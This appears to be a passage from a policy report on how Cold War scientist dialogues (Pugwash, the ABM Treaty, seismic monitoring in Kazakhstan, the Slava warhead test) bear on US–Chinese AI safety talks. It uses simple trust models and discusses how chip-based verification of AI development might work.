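The Soviet leadership could reverse itself just as quickly. In 1987 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently back from internal exile, argued in public that Gorbachev should stop making nuclear cuts depend on limits to President Reagan's missile defence programme. According to Physics Today, the leadership endorsed that view two weeks later. The change came so soon that Gorbachev had probably been considering it already, and Sakharov may have made it easier to defend.

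Evangelista finds that when the Soviet system opened up after 1989, scientists became freer to promote their policies but less able to get them adopted, because a persuaded leader could no longer simply give the order. This is useful evidence for his theory, since many of the scientists and their ideas stayed the same while the political system changed. But the country was also collapsing, which would have made any policy harder to adopt.

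It is uncertain how far the theory applies to China. In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to leaders that Soviet scientists had, and whether those leaders could follow the scientists' advice against the wishes of the security establishment. He also notes that Chinese and American experts have many more ways to meet than Soviet and American experts did, so a meeting between arms-control scientists is less special.

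### The case against missile defence

The most famous claim that a track-two dialogue influenced governments concerns the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two small missile defence sites each, which they later cut to one, and banned either from defending its whole territory. On its face the bargain seems strange, because each country promised to leave most of its people unprotected.

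American scientists had worked out the case for limiting missile defences by the early 1960s. Part of their argument was that defences would speed up the arms race. Suppose a country thinks it needs 100 warheads to reach their targets in order to deter an attack. If the enemy's defences stop a share *p* of incoming warheads, the country has to launch 100/(1 − *p*), or 200 if the defences stop half. But nobody knows how well the enemy's system works, so cautious planners assume the worst. If they fear it could stop 80 per cent, they build 500 warheads. If the system then stops only 10 per cent, 450 warheads would get through, and the country that built the defences would be much worse off than if it had built none.

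The other part concerns a crisis. If each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles and a defence that can stop 100, the defence is nearly useless against a full attack, because 900 warheads get through. But a country that strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground can then stop the remaining 100. The defence might therefore tempt a country to strike first, and each side knows that the other can do this calculation.

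The idea of preserving the enemy's ability to retaliate was foreign to Soviet scientists, because their country was building a missile defence around Moscow and its planners still hoped to strike first if they saw an attack coming. When Americans made the case for it to the Soviet Pugwash delegation at a conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the head of the delegation was very sceptical.

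The argument reached Moscow through diplomats as well as through Pugwash. On 16 January 1964 William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Foster suggested that both countries could give up large missile defences, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion. The PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024) quotes Dobrynin's memoirs, which describe the lunch. A Soviet leader who later repeated the American argument could therefore have heard it from a diplomat, a scientist or a newspaper.

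But the scientists had more time to make their case. In June 1964 a smaller group, the Soviet–American Disarmament Study, met off the record in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired the American side with money from the Ford Foundation, and Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. By the end of the year the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was noticeably more sympathetic. Two Americans who had met him before and after credited the informal meetings in between. Their account is quite good evidence of persuasion, although both had an interest in having persuaded him.

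### Kosygin says no

In early 1967 British ministers asked the Soviet prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin, about missile defence. According to a record in the National Security Archive (1967), he replied that he fully understood the view that defences on one side prompted new offensive weapons on the other. But he didn't accept the conclusion, and said that if every country perfected its defences, nuclear war would become impossible and people could live in peace. According to another British record in the archive, he asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

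That June, Kosygin met President Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson said he had held back from authorising a full missile defence system so that the two countries could explore limits, and he asked when his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin objected that the Americans seemed to want to discuss only defensive systems. Johnson answered that he meant offensive weapons as well, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. But Read noted afterwards in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* that Kosygin was still "shocked" by McNamara's claim that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. McNamara explained the theory to him over lunch, and the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused".

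British records show that Kosygin could already state the argument accurately before the Glassboro summit, so it is unlikely that the summit was a failure to communicate which the scientists later corrected. He thought the argument immoral, and he suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union give up its defences while the United States kept its larger missile force. He needed a reason to believe that the bargain would serve Soviet interests, and he was more likely to accept one from his own experts than from McNamara.

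### Three days in Moscow

The study group met again in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967, this time with Kissinger among the Americans. Since the previous meeting, the United States had decided to deploy a "thin" missile defence, officially against China. The American minutes, published as the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, show how the group responded to the argument. Ten Soviet participants attended, and several other people sat at the back and said nothing.

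Doty began by calling mutual deterrence an unpleasant code to live by, but one that had worked. He said each side assessed the other's weapons cautiously and overreacted, which left both with more powerful systems and less security. Jack Ruina, an engineer who had worked on missile defence for the Pentagon, doubted that even an advanced version of the American system would be a sure defence. He also told the Soviet participants that their own defences had made it hard for American opponents of missile defence to win the debate at home.

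The Americans then gave the example of the missiles the United States was developing at the time, which would carry several warheads each so that some would get past the Soviet defences. George Rathjens, another of the scientists, admitted that this might be an overreaction. Ruina saw a further danger, because such missiles could do more damage than ordinary ones and the Soviet Union might think they were meant for a first strike.

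Aleksandr Shchukin, a Soviet specialist in radio engineering, asked whether the Americans were really saying that missile defences had caused the new warheads, and said he disagreed if they were. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian, was pleased to hear the Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he thought was very different from what they had said at Udaipur. Wiesner replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess the effects of missile defence.

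Ideas were moving in both directions. The Americans argued that defences drive an arms race, and the Soviet participants insisted that neither country could limit defences without limiting missiles. Kosygin had made the same objection at Glassboro, and by December the Americans at the meeting accepted it. The usual story, in which American scientists taught Soviet scientists and those scientists taught the Kremlin, leaves out this Soviet influence on the Americans.

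Vietnam took up much of the second day. Millionshchikov said he couldn't imagine an arms agreement while the war risked a military confrontation between the two countries, but their governments signed one in May 1972, with the war still going on. His participation in the meeting is more informative than his forecast, because a year earlier his own government had forbidden it over the war.

Some of the people at the Moscow meeting later worked directly on the treaty. Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser thirteen months later, and Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation to the official talks. Organisers can invite people who might hold office later, but they can't plan the appointments, so the Moscow meeting was lucky to have included both men. Shchukin had already heard the argument and objected to part of it before the official talks, so his presence there doesn't show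 that he had changed his mind.

### Rival explanations for the treaty

On 1 July 1968, the American and Soviet governments announced talks on limiting both offensive missiles and missile defences. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. Within about a year of their start, Soviet negotiators were proposing to limit only missile defences, while the Americans insisted on including offensive missiles. The Soviet Union had almost exactly reversed the position Kosygin took at Glassboro.

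Several people who knew the scientists credit them with this reversal. Von Hippel writes that Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich helped persuade their government. According to Physics Today, a group of Soviet scientists recalled in 1983 that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile. The 1972 memorandum from Millionshchikov's papers credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to the ABM Treaty and five other agreements, including the ban on biological weapons. But the memorandum was an official's report to his academy on fifteen years of foreign conferences, so he had a strong incentive to list as many agreements as possible.

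The most thorough case is in Evangelista's *Unarmed forces* (1999), which shows that Soviet Pugwash scientists, or their superiors at the Academy, had access to the small group of leaders who made the decision, and that those leaders paid attention to the meetings. At a conference in 1967, for example, a senior Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences, a Soviet military official argued against it, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. But the surviving records contain very little about what the scientists told the leaders in private, so Evangelista has to infer their influence from access and timing.

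Cost is one alternative explanation. An American briefing for NATO, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967* (1967), suggested that budget pressure might lead the Soviet Union to slow or limit its anti-ballistic missile system. Yet Kosygin knew about the cost in 1967 and scorned the Americans for mentioning it. The Soviet Union also kept paying for many offensive missiles. Cost alone doesn't explain why it saved money on defences in particular, unless its leaders had also concluded that defences were poor value.

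Soviet leaders may well have concluded this because missile defence didn't work. By 1972 the Soviet Union had had years of trouble with its own projects, and technical advisers may have told the leaders that an effective defence was impossible. Giving up something that doesn't work in exchange for better relations is an easy decision, and the leaders could have made it without accepting any theory of arms races. This is probably the strongest rival explanation, but it is hard to separate from the scientists' influence. American specialists had been telling Soviet scientists since 1964 that missile defence could be beaten, so some of the pessimism in Moscow may have come from the meetings.

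American deployment fits the timing at least as well. In June 1967 the United States had not decided to build a missile defence, and Kosygin saw no need to limit one. A year later the United States was building one, with better computers and radar than the Soviet Union had, and Moscow wanted to talk. On this view, Soviet leaders signed the treaty to stop an American system. American officials knew that their position was weaker than it looked. Their briefing notes for defending the treaty, *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), said that American deployment would be limited in any case and that a race might not get political support, but Soviet leaders could not count on that.

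Kissinger and Dobrynin also negotiated through a secret channel, which the official delegations knew little about. In May 1971 they reached a compromise in which the governments would concentrate on a treaty limiting defences and agree on some limits to offensive missiles at the same time. The channel explains how they got past a deadlock, but not why the Soviet Union had come to want limits on defences, since it had been proposing them before the compromise.

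Some invented figures show how the scientists could have been very important even if the treaty might easily have happened without them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the leaders already thought missile defence was hopeless, in which case the scientists' advice made no difference. Otherwise, suppose their advice raised the chance of a treaty from 20 to 80 per cent. Overall, the advice then raised the chance by 30 percentage points. Someone who puts more weight on American deployment would choose lower figures.

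The case is therefore good evidence that repeated meetings can change the views of experts who hold high positions, and weaker evidence that those experts changed a government's decision. It doesn't show how often this happens, because scholars study Pugwash largely for its apparent success. The treaty also didn't depend on the two governments trusting each other more. The scientists came to trust one another, which probably made the Soviet scientists more willing to believe that the Americans meant what they said. But they took home an argument about Soviet interests that a colleague could check without trusting any American.

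### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The Pugwash scientists argued about strategy in general. In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, an idea that came from thinking about specific crises. That origin is closer to the scenario exercises on AI than the Pugwash discussions are.

In the early 1980s Senator Sam Nunn worried that a terrorist group or a third country might set off a nuclear weapon and that each superpower would blame the other. He asked the US Strategic Air Command how well it could identify the source of such an attack, and the answer did not reassure him. Nunn and another senator, John Warner, formed a working group of former officials and military officers. In 1983 the group proposed centres in Washington and Moscow to deal with nuclear incidents. At Harvard, William Ury and Richard Smoke studied how crises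 escalate. Their 1984 report to the American arms control agency, *Beyond the Hotline*, also recommended a crisis control centre.

Soviet experts don't seem to have helped design these first proposals. The idea reached the American government through Congress and a study that one of its agencies had received, and it reached the Soviet government mainly through official diplomacy. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 to have experts look into it. The experts met twice in 1986, and formal negotiations in 1987 produced the agreement. In its own account, the American government gives much of the credit to its consultations with Nunn and Warner.

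The centres are therefore weak evidence for joint exercises, though they are good evidence that imagining a crisis can produce a workable proposal. It helped that the authors included a senator who voted on the defence budget and former officials whom the administration knew. Private conversations with Soviet scholars may have made Moscow more receptive, but the main steps can be explained without them.

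The two governments also changed the proposal considerably. The American planners had imagined places where officials from both countries would work on a crisis together. The governments instead built a pair of national offices, each with its own staff, connected by a link for sending documents. The offices exchange routine notifications, such as warnings of missile launches, and leave crises to the hotline and the diplomats. Joint crisis management would have required each side to show the other what it knew when doing so was most dangerous. The governments kept the notifications, which were much less risky.

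### Good access without results

In each successful case, the participants met often enough to get past their first objections, and at least one of them could reach someone with the power to decide. They also brought a specific proposal to a government that was already looking for something like it. By 1968 the Soviet leaders had other reasons to want an arms agreement, and in 1985 both leaders needed modest steps they could announce after a summit.

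Whether a government is already interested seems to matter more than access. In the 1980s Velikhov and his Soviet colleagues tried to repeat the success of the 1960s with the roles reversed, working through American scientists to convince the American government that missile defence was a mistake. They met Americans of every opinion, including the programme's best-known supporter, Edward Teller, and published a technical book. By von Hippel's account, they had a negligible direct effect on the American debate.

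The same work had much more influence in Moscow, where it helped persuade Gorbachev to answer the American programme with cheap countermeasures instead of a Soviet copy. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Velikhov had taken part in a Central Committee review around 1980 that rejected space-based interceptors as too costly and vulnerable. His contacts with Americans gave him better arguments for a conclusion Soviet experts had already reached.

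The seismic stations in Kazakhstan are an even clearer example. The organisers had friends on both sides, Gorbachev's support and working equipment. The project showed that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring on its territory, which von Hippel thinks had a rather big political impact before the 1987 missile treaty. Its supporters had also hoped that the United States would join Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests, but the Reagan administration never did.

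Access to a Soviet leader wasn't always enough either. Evangelista also examines nuclear testing and the size of the army under Leonid Brezhnev, who signed the ABM Treaty, and finds that transnational campaigners had much less success on these issues. Talks on reducing troops in central Europe opened in 1973 and ended sixteen years later without an agreement. Limits on missile defence required Brezhnev to give up a weapon that had disappointed him, while troop cuts would have reduced the forces that held Eastern Europe.

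Even a formal agreement among experts can fail to produce results. In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met in Geneva at their governments' request and agreed on a network of stations to detect nuclear tests. The three governments promptly opened negotiations on a ban. The American delegation then presented new data suggesting that the network might need to be larger, and asked whether a country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a big hole. The data may have been sound, but the Soviet side found it hard to believe that the Americans would change their position on something so important for purely scientific reasons.

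## Why a shared fear does not make a promise reliable

Washington and Beijing could agree on the dangers of AI and still distrust each other, much as the test-ban negotiators did after the Geneva meeting of 1958. Suppose both governments fear losing control of advanced systems and would be better off if they both slowed down. Each still has to judge whether the other will keep a promise to slow down when it could gain by speeding up in secret.

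According to Yoder and Haynes (2020) in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines trust as a state's estimate of the chance that its rival would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) concluded that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

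### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose two countries each choose whether to hold back or race. A country gets R if both hold back, T if it races alone, P if both race, and S if it holds back alone. A trustworthy country values R above T, so it is content to hold back as long as the other does. An untrustworthy country values T above R and will race whatever the other does.

Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy and will hold back. Restraint is then worth pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing is worth pT + (1 − p)P. A trustworthy country should restrain itself only if

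p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

Here P − S is what the country loses by trusting a rival that cheats, and R − T is what it gains by trusting a rival that keeps its promise.

This condition can be demanding. With the invented values R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −5, p must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. A government that is 80 per cent sure of its rival's good faith should still race, even though it would much prefer that neither side did.

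Verification can reduce how confident a country needs to be that its rival will keep its promise. If inspectors would notice cheating early enough for the country to catch up, being exploited would do less harm. Raising S from −5 to −1 lowers the required probability to 2/3. Inspections may also change the rival's behaviour, since a cheat who expects to be caught has less to gain from racing alone.

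### What fear does to the calculation

Whether a shared fear of AI makes restraint much easier depends on whose AI each government fears. Suppose a government becomes convinced that its rival's systems may escape and do harm everywhere. A race between the two now looks worse, so P falls from 1 to −3. Holding back while the rival races also looks worse, because an escaped system would harm both countries, so S falls from −5 to −9. The difference between P and S is still 6, so the government still needs a probability of 0.86 that its rival will hold back.

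The government needs less trust if it also fears its own systems, because racing alone is then much less appealing. If T falls from 3 to −1, the required probability drops to 6/11, or about 0.55.

The rival's fear has to be strong as well as sincere. Suppose that winning the race is worth 6 to the rival, a catastrophe caused by its own AI is worth −10, and mutual restraint is worth 4. If it sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4, so it will race. At 20 per cent, racing alone is worth only 2.8, so it would rather hold back. Experts from the two countries could spend three days agreeing that loss of control is a terrible danger without finding out whether their governments think it likely enough to make restraint the better choice.

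### Good manners and costly signals

Cheap talk means statements that hostile states can make as easily as peaceful ones. Behaviour at a joint exercise is better evidence of a state's intentions, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose a government initially puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.5. Trustworthy rivals behave cooperatively in an exercise 90 per cent of the time, and untrustworthy ones imitate them 80 per cent of the time. After a cooperative exercise, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

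A costly signal is an action that an untrustworthy state would be unlikely to take. If trustworthy rivals take it 90 per cent of the time and untrustworthy ones 20 per cent, seeing it raises the probability that a rival is trustworthy from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. That is enough for restraint if verification has lowered the required probability to 0.67, but not if the requirement is still 0.86.

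Later exercises add much less evidence than early ones, because a government that can send polite experts to one meeting can send them to fourteen, the number of rounds the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has held. Fourteen cooperative rounds would raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.84 if each were independent evidence. Since they aren't independent, the actual increase would be smaller.

When trust is low, Kydd suggests starting with a smaller bargain, but not one that is too small. In his model, two players face the same choice twice, and the first round can be worth more or less than the second. The payments in Yoder and Haynes's experiment show why the size matters. A hostile player who pretends to be benign in the first round gives up 33 cents, multiplied by that round's weight relative to the second. The pretense may lead a benign partner to cooperate in the second round, which is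 worth an extra 67 cents, or about 22 cents on average if only one partner in three is benign. The expected gain therefore no longer exceeds the loss once the first round is worth about two-thirds as much as the second. But if the first round is worth more than about twice the second, benign players won't risk cooperating in it.

Exercises alone are unlikely to build trust, because a hostile government gives up almost nothing when its retired colonels cooperate in a game about the fictional Green-Land.

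Yoder and Haynes tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates. Each player knew whether his own payments made him benign or hostile, but knew only the odds that his partner was benign. The players behaved roughly as Kydd expected. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player was benign. Their share rose to nearly 85 per cent when the first round was worth twice as much as the second.

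The players in the experiment were much more suspicious than they should have been. Even with two-thirds of partners benign and a first round of the best size, pairs of benign players cooperated in the second round only 54 per cent of the time. In one version, a benign player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating at first and 65 cents by refusing, but many still refused. Kydd had argued that trustworthy states can reassure each other however little they trust each other at first, but here low initial trust made cooperation much harder.

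Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that ministers may be better at this than students. The players also couldn't talk to each other, whereas joint exercises are meant to get rivals talking. Talking could help two benign governments agree on which small bargain to try first, even if it can't prove that either is benign.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union sent something close to a costly signal in July 1986, when it let American scientists set up seismic stations near its main nuclear test site. It had stopped testing in August 1985, and officials in the Reagan administration suggested that it might be cheating with small explosions. A government that was cheating would have been foolish to let foreign seismologists in. NRDC, the environmental group that ran the American side, expected the permanent instruments to detect explosions of just a few tons, at a time when the legal limit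 for a test was 150,000 tons (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986).

The science had improved enough to make such monitoring worthwhile. Opponents of a test ban had warned that a country could wait for an earthquake and hide a test in the shaking. But most of an earthquake's signal energy is at low frequencies, so a seismologist can filter those out and look for the explosion in what remains. In 1979, a Norwegian station had used this method to detect a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan during an earthquake in the Aleutians. Frank von Hippel showed the record to Gorbachev at a meeting in July 1986.

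Who sent the signal is less clear. In *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), von Hippel repeats a story he heard from Evgenii Velikhov. Hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, objected to the foreigners, and Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1997), Velikhov recalls discussing the stations with Gorbachev and Marshal Akhromeyev, the military chief, and getting permission beforehand.

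Both accounts could be true if Gorbachev agreed in private and then met resistance. If Velikhov acted before his government approved, the seismologists' arrival is mainly evidence about Velikhov. Gorbachev's decision to let them stay, against the wishes of his hardliners, is better evidence about the Soviet leadership.

The monitoring also ran in only one direction at first. The agreement provided for three stations around each country's main test site, but the Reagan administration wouldn't let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a device for measuring its size. The Soviet side declined, and NRDC couldn't invite the seismologists to Nevada until two years later, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

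The stations seem to have changed some minds in Congress. NRDC reported that several moderate members of the House saw them as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. In August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests for a year, the first binding moratorium on testing it had ever adopted. NRDC had reason to exaggerate its influence on the vote. Negotiators from the House and Senate dropped the measure just before the Reykjavik summit that October.

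The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in February 1987. Von Hippel and Kurokawa explain that the Reagan administration had stayed out of the moratorium because it wanted to keep developing new types of nuclear weapon. If so, it preferred being the only side testing to a mutual halt, and no evidence of Soviet honesty could have persuaded it to stop. Congress forced a halt to US testing in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

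A visit to a radar station in Siberia may have been a more revealing signal. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of building the radar in breach of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. In 1987 Velikhov took a group of Americans there, including three members of the House. The visitors found that it was an early-warning radar, as the United States had charged, but too fragile to direct a missile defence in a nuclear war. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began tearing the radar down.

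A state that wanted to keep cheating would be unlikely to show visitors the proof and then destroy an expensive installation. Yet the admission also confirmed that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty its own scientists had helped bring about. An American could reasonably have come away trusting Gorbachev more, but Soviet treaty commitments in general a little less.

### A warhead at sea

On 5 July 1989, American physicists put a radiation detector on the launch tube of a nuclear-armed cruise missile aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta in the Black Sea. According to *The Black Sea Experiment* (Fetter, von Hippel and colleagues, 1990), neither superpower had knowingly let foreigners bring such a sensitive instrument so close to one of its warheads before.

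The physicists wanted to know whether inspectors could check a limit on these missiles, whose nuclear and conventional versions often looked identical. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify them through a steel tube. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990) report in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* that about 24 minutes of measurements revealed both materials. They estimated that their equipment could have identified the warhead from about four metres away. A Soviet helicopter with a large neutron detector picked up the warhead from more than 70 metres away.

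Soviet officers could have defeated the gamma-ray test by wrapping the warhead in tungsten, though an inspector could probably have spotted the shielding. They might also have moved the warhead elsewhere on the ship. So the experiment showed that inspectors could check a particular launch tube if the navy let them aboard, but it revealed much less about whether they could find a weapon the navy wanted to hide.

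The physicists also concluded that the measurements would give a rival no detailed information about the warhead's design. They did learn some things they hadn't expected, such as that the warhead contained uranium that had been through a reactor. Even so, they had shown that an inspector can tell whether a missile is nuclear, which a treaty depends on, without learning how to build the warhead.

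The experiment was a weaker signal of peaceful intentions than the seismic stations. The United States was ahead in nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships, and the Soviet Union wanted to limit them. A hostile Soviet Union would have wanted the same thing and might well have lent out the cruiser for a day. The US Navy opposed Soviet inspections and refused to say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. That September, American and Soviet officials agreed to set the issue aside so that their wider arms talks could continue. Soviet physicists later revealed that they had already flown the helicopter's detector over American ships without permission.

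### The biological weapons programme

Throughout these exchanges, the Soviet Union was secretly making biological weapons. It had signed the 1972 convention banning them, but the convention had no inspectors. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which hid much of the work behind vaccines and other ordinary medicine.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1988, two years after the seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan, Soviet medical experts travelled to the United States and presented the same story to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the biological weapons programme had existed.

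Some of the people involved in scientific contacts with the West certainly knew about the Soviet biological weapons programme. According to Ken Alibek, who defected from the programme, Yuri Ovchinnikov, an internationally respected biochemist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had helped persuade Soviet leaders to use the new methods of genetics for weapons. Alibek also wrote that Gorbachev approved a plan to expand the programme. Much less is publicly known about the physicists who organised the nuclear exchanges. Secrecy within the Soviet Union was strict enough that many of them could have known nothing about the programme, and their work on seismometers doesn't show whether they did.

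Anyone who relies on exercises to judge a rival faces a serious problem when the participants don't know what their own government is doing. An expert who sincerely believes that his country has no secret programme will seem honest however long he is questioned. A hostile government can imitate a trustworthy one almost perfectly by sending such experts. If hostile and trustworthy governments are equally likely to send honest delegates, an observer who thought there was a 0.5 probability that the government was trustworthy should not change that estimate because its delegates are honest.

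Gorbachev's case also shows that when a leader takes risks to prove good faith in one field, we may learn little about his government's conduct in another. He took real political risks to open a nuclear test site in Kazakhstan while, on Alibek's account, his government was breaking its promise about anthrax and smallpox. An American who concluded from the opening of the site that Gorbachev was generally trustworthy would have been partly right, but badly wrong about biological weapons. China or the United States might likewise be open about how it tests military drones but secretive about its most capable AI models.

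### Whether friendship can do the work of a signal

Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, thinks that theories like Kydd's leave out what diplomats care about most. In *Trusting Enemies*, which Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019) debate in *Roundtable XI-4*, he argues that leaders can form a bond by meeting face to face. Each must first accept that the other may be acting out of fear. They then pick up cues about each other's character, come to see each other as human beings, and start to care about each other's security. Eventually they stop calculating the risk of betrayal, which Wheeler calls "bonding trust".

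Wheeler has a good argument against relying on costly signals. The receiver decides how costly a signal looks. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt took an enormous risk in 1977 when he flew to Jerusalem and recognised Israel in front of its parliament, yet on Wheeler's account the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, didn't read the visit as proof of peaceful intentions. In the example above, the 20 per cent chance that a hostile rival would imitate the signal is also the receiving government's guess. If a suspicious government puts the chance at 60 per cent instead, the signal raises its trust from 0.5 to only 0.6. Wheeler thinks leaders need a personal bond before they can read such signals correctly.

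Janice Stein, one of Wheeler's critics, draws the opposite lesson from Sadat's visit. Sadat and Begin disliked each other intensely, but she thinks most of Israel's senior leaders read Sadat's intentions correctly, and two years of hard bargaining produced a peace that has lasted for decades. She also points to President Trump and Kim Jong Un, who praised each other warmly but failed to agree on North Korea's nuclear weapons. Wheeler replies that it was too early to judge that case, and that one or both leaders may have been faking the bond. That reply concedes a lot, because it implies that hostile leaders could fake warmth to win concessions.

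Of the three relationships Wheeler studies in detail, only the American–Soviet one, between Gorbachev and two American presidents, led to both a bond and an agreement. The prime ministers of India and Pakistan came to trust each other in the late 1990s, but the head of Pakistan's army wrecked their peace effort by attacking Indian positions at Kargil. Keren Yarhi-Milo, another critic, points out that the theory doesn't explain how trust passes from two leaders to the people around them. This problem is even greater for unofficial exercises, where the people who bond don't control policy.

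The experience of physicists in the 1980s suggests a more modest role for friendship. When von Hippel visited Moscow in 1983, he and his colleagues worried that their hosts would use them for propaganda. After the first day of meetings, he became convinced that Velikhov was working on the same problem as he was. He took a risk in trusting Velikhov, since the Soviet Union had not yet offered any costly signal. Because the two men trusted each other, they were able to arrange one three years later.

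A bond can also make a signal more effective. Suppose friendships and good reports from meetings have raised a government's trust from 0.5 to 0.6. A costly signal that would have raised trust from 0.5 to 0.82 now raises it from 0.6 to about 0.87, just above the 0.86 that restraint requires without verification. This is probably the best argument for the personal side of joint exercises, and it fits Yoder and Haynes's finding that initial trust matters more than Kydd thought. But friendship can't replace the signal, because a government whose trust stays at 0.6 should still race.

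### What governments could verify about AI

AI has no equivalent of plutonium, a rare material that can be detected through a steel tube, but advanced chips come closest. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that companies need many thousands of these chips to train the most capable systems. Projects on that scale are hard to hide, so governments can probably see much of each other's progress. But Barnett and Scher warn that this could change, for instance if developers learned to use less hardware.

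Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are being used for. A building full of chips could be used to train a dangerous new model or to answer questions from the users of an old one. Barnett and Scher, who want countries to be able to halt frontier AI development together, list about 400 open research questions, including which computers governments would need to watch and how they could make sure that computers they already know about aren't being used to break a halt. Ideas and finished models are also among the things that matter most. A researcher can leave the building with an idea for a more efficient training method, and a rival can copy a finished model if its owner fails to guard it.

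Other promises would be even harder to check. For example, the two presidents' 2024 pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions applies inside command centres, which neither country is likely to let the other inspect.

Inspectors of AI need something like the test on the *Slava*, which answers one question and gives away little else. They might want to confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed size without seeing the model or the data. Each side would worry about what the other's equipment was really recording. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists this among several dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could expose sensitive information, help the rival catch up, or make everyone's AI more capable, and either side could plant a backdoor in equipment that they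 build together.

They nevertheless conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be among the most suitable subjects for rivals to study together. There is some precedent for sharing safety technology with an enemy. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons, and both countries were safer if neither had an accident. There are also researchers who could do such work on AI, since China has been the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers since 2017.

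Imperfect verification can still be useful. Suppose the country that loses everything if its rival cheats undetected (S = −5) gets 0 if inspectors catch the rival in time. If inspectors would catch cheating 40 per cent of the time, being exploited is worth −3 on average, and the country needs a probability of 0.80 before it restrains itself. One costly signal from the rival, which raises that probability to 0.82, is then enough. If the country has only a cooperative exercise to go on, the probability is 0.53, and inspectors would have to catch cheating about 39 times out of 40.

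## What the US–Chinese AI talks have led to since 2023

None of the AI agreements the United States and China have announced provides for inspectors. Since November 2023 the two governments have promised to hold talks, said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

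Members of the unofficial dialogues had called for something close to each of these steps before the governments took it. But experts recommend many things, and the governments had other reasons to act, so the order of events alone is weak evidence that the dialogues influenced them.

### From California to Geneva

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had been meeting for four years by then, and their organisers had hoped to give the governments the confidence to deal with each other directly. Both governments could see that American and Chinese experts were able to discuss military AI without quarrelling, which may have made official talks look less risky.

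Biden and Xi hardly needed that encouragement to agree to talks, though. ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, and two weeks before Woodside both countries had signed a declaration on AI risks at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain. The two presidents hadn't met for a year and wanted the meeting to produce a result, and a promise to hold talks was about the easiest one to agree on.

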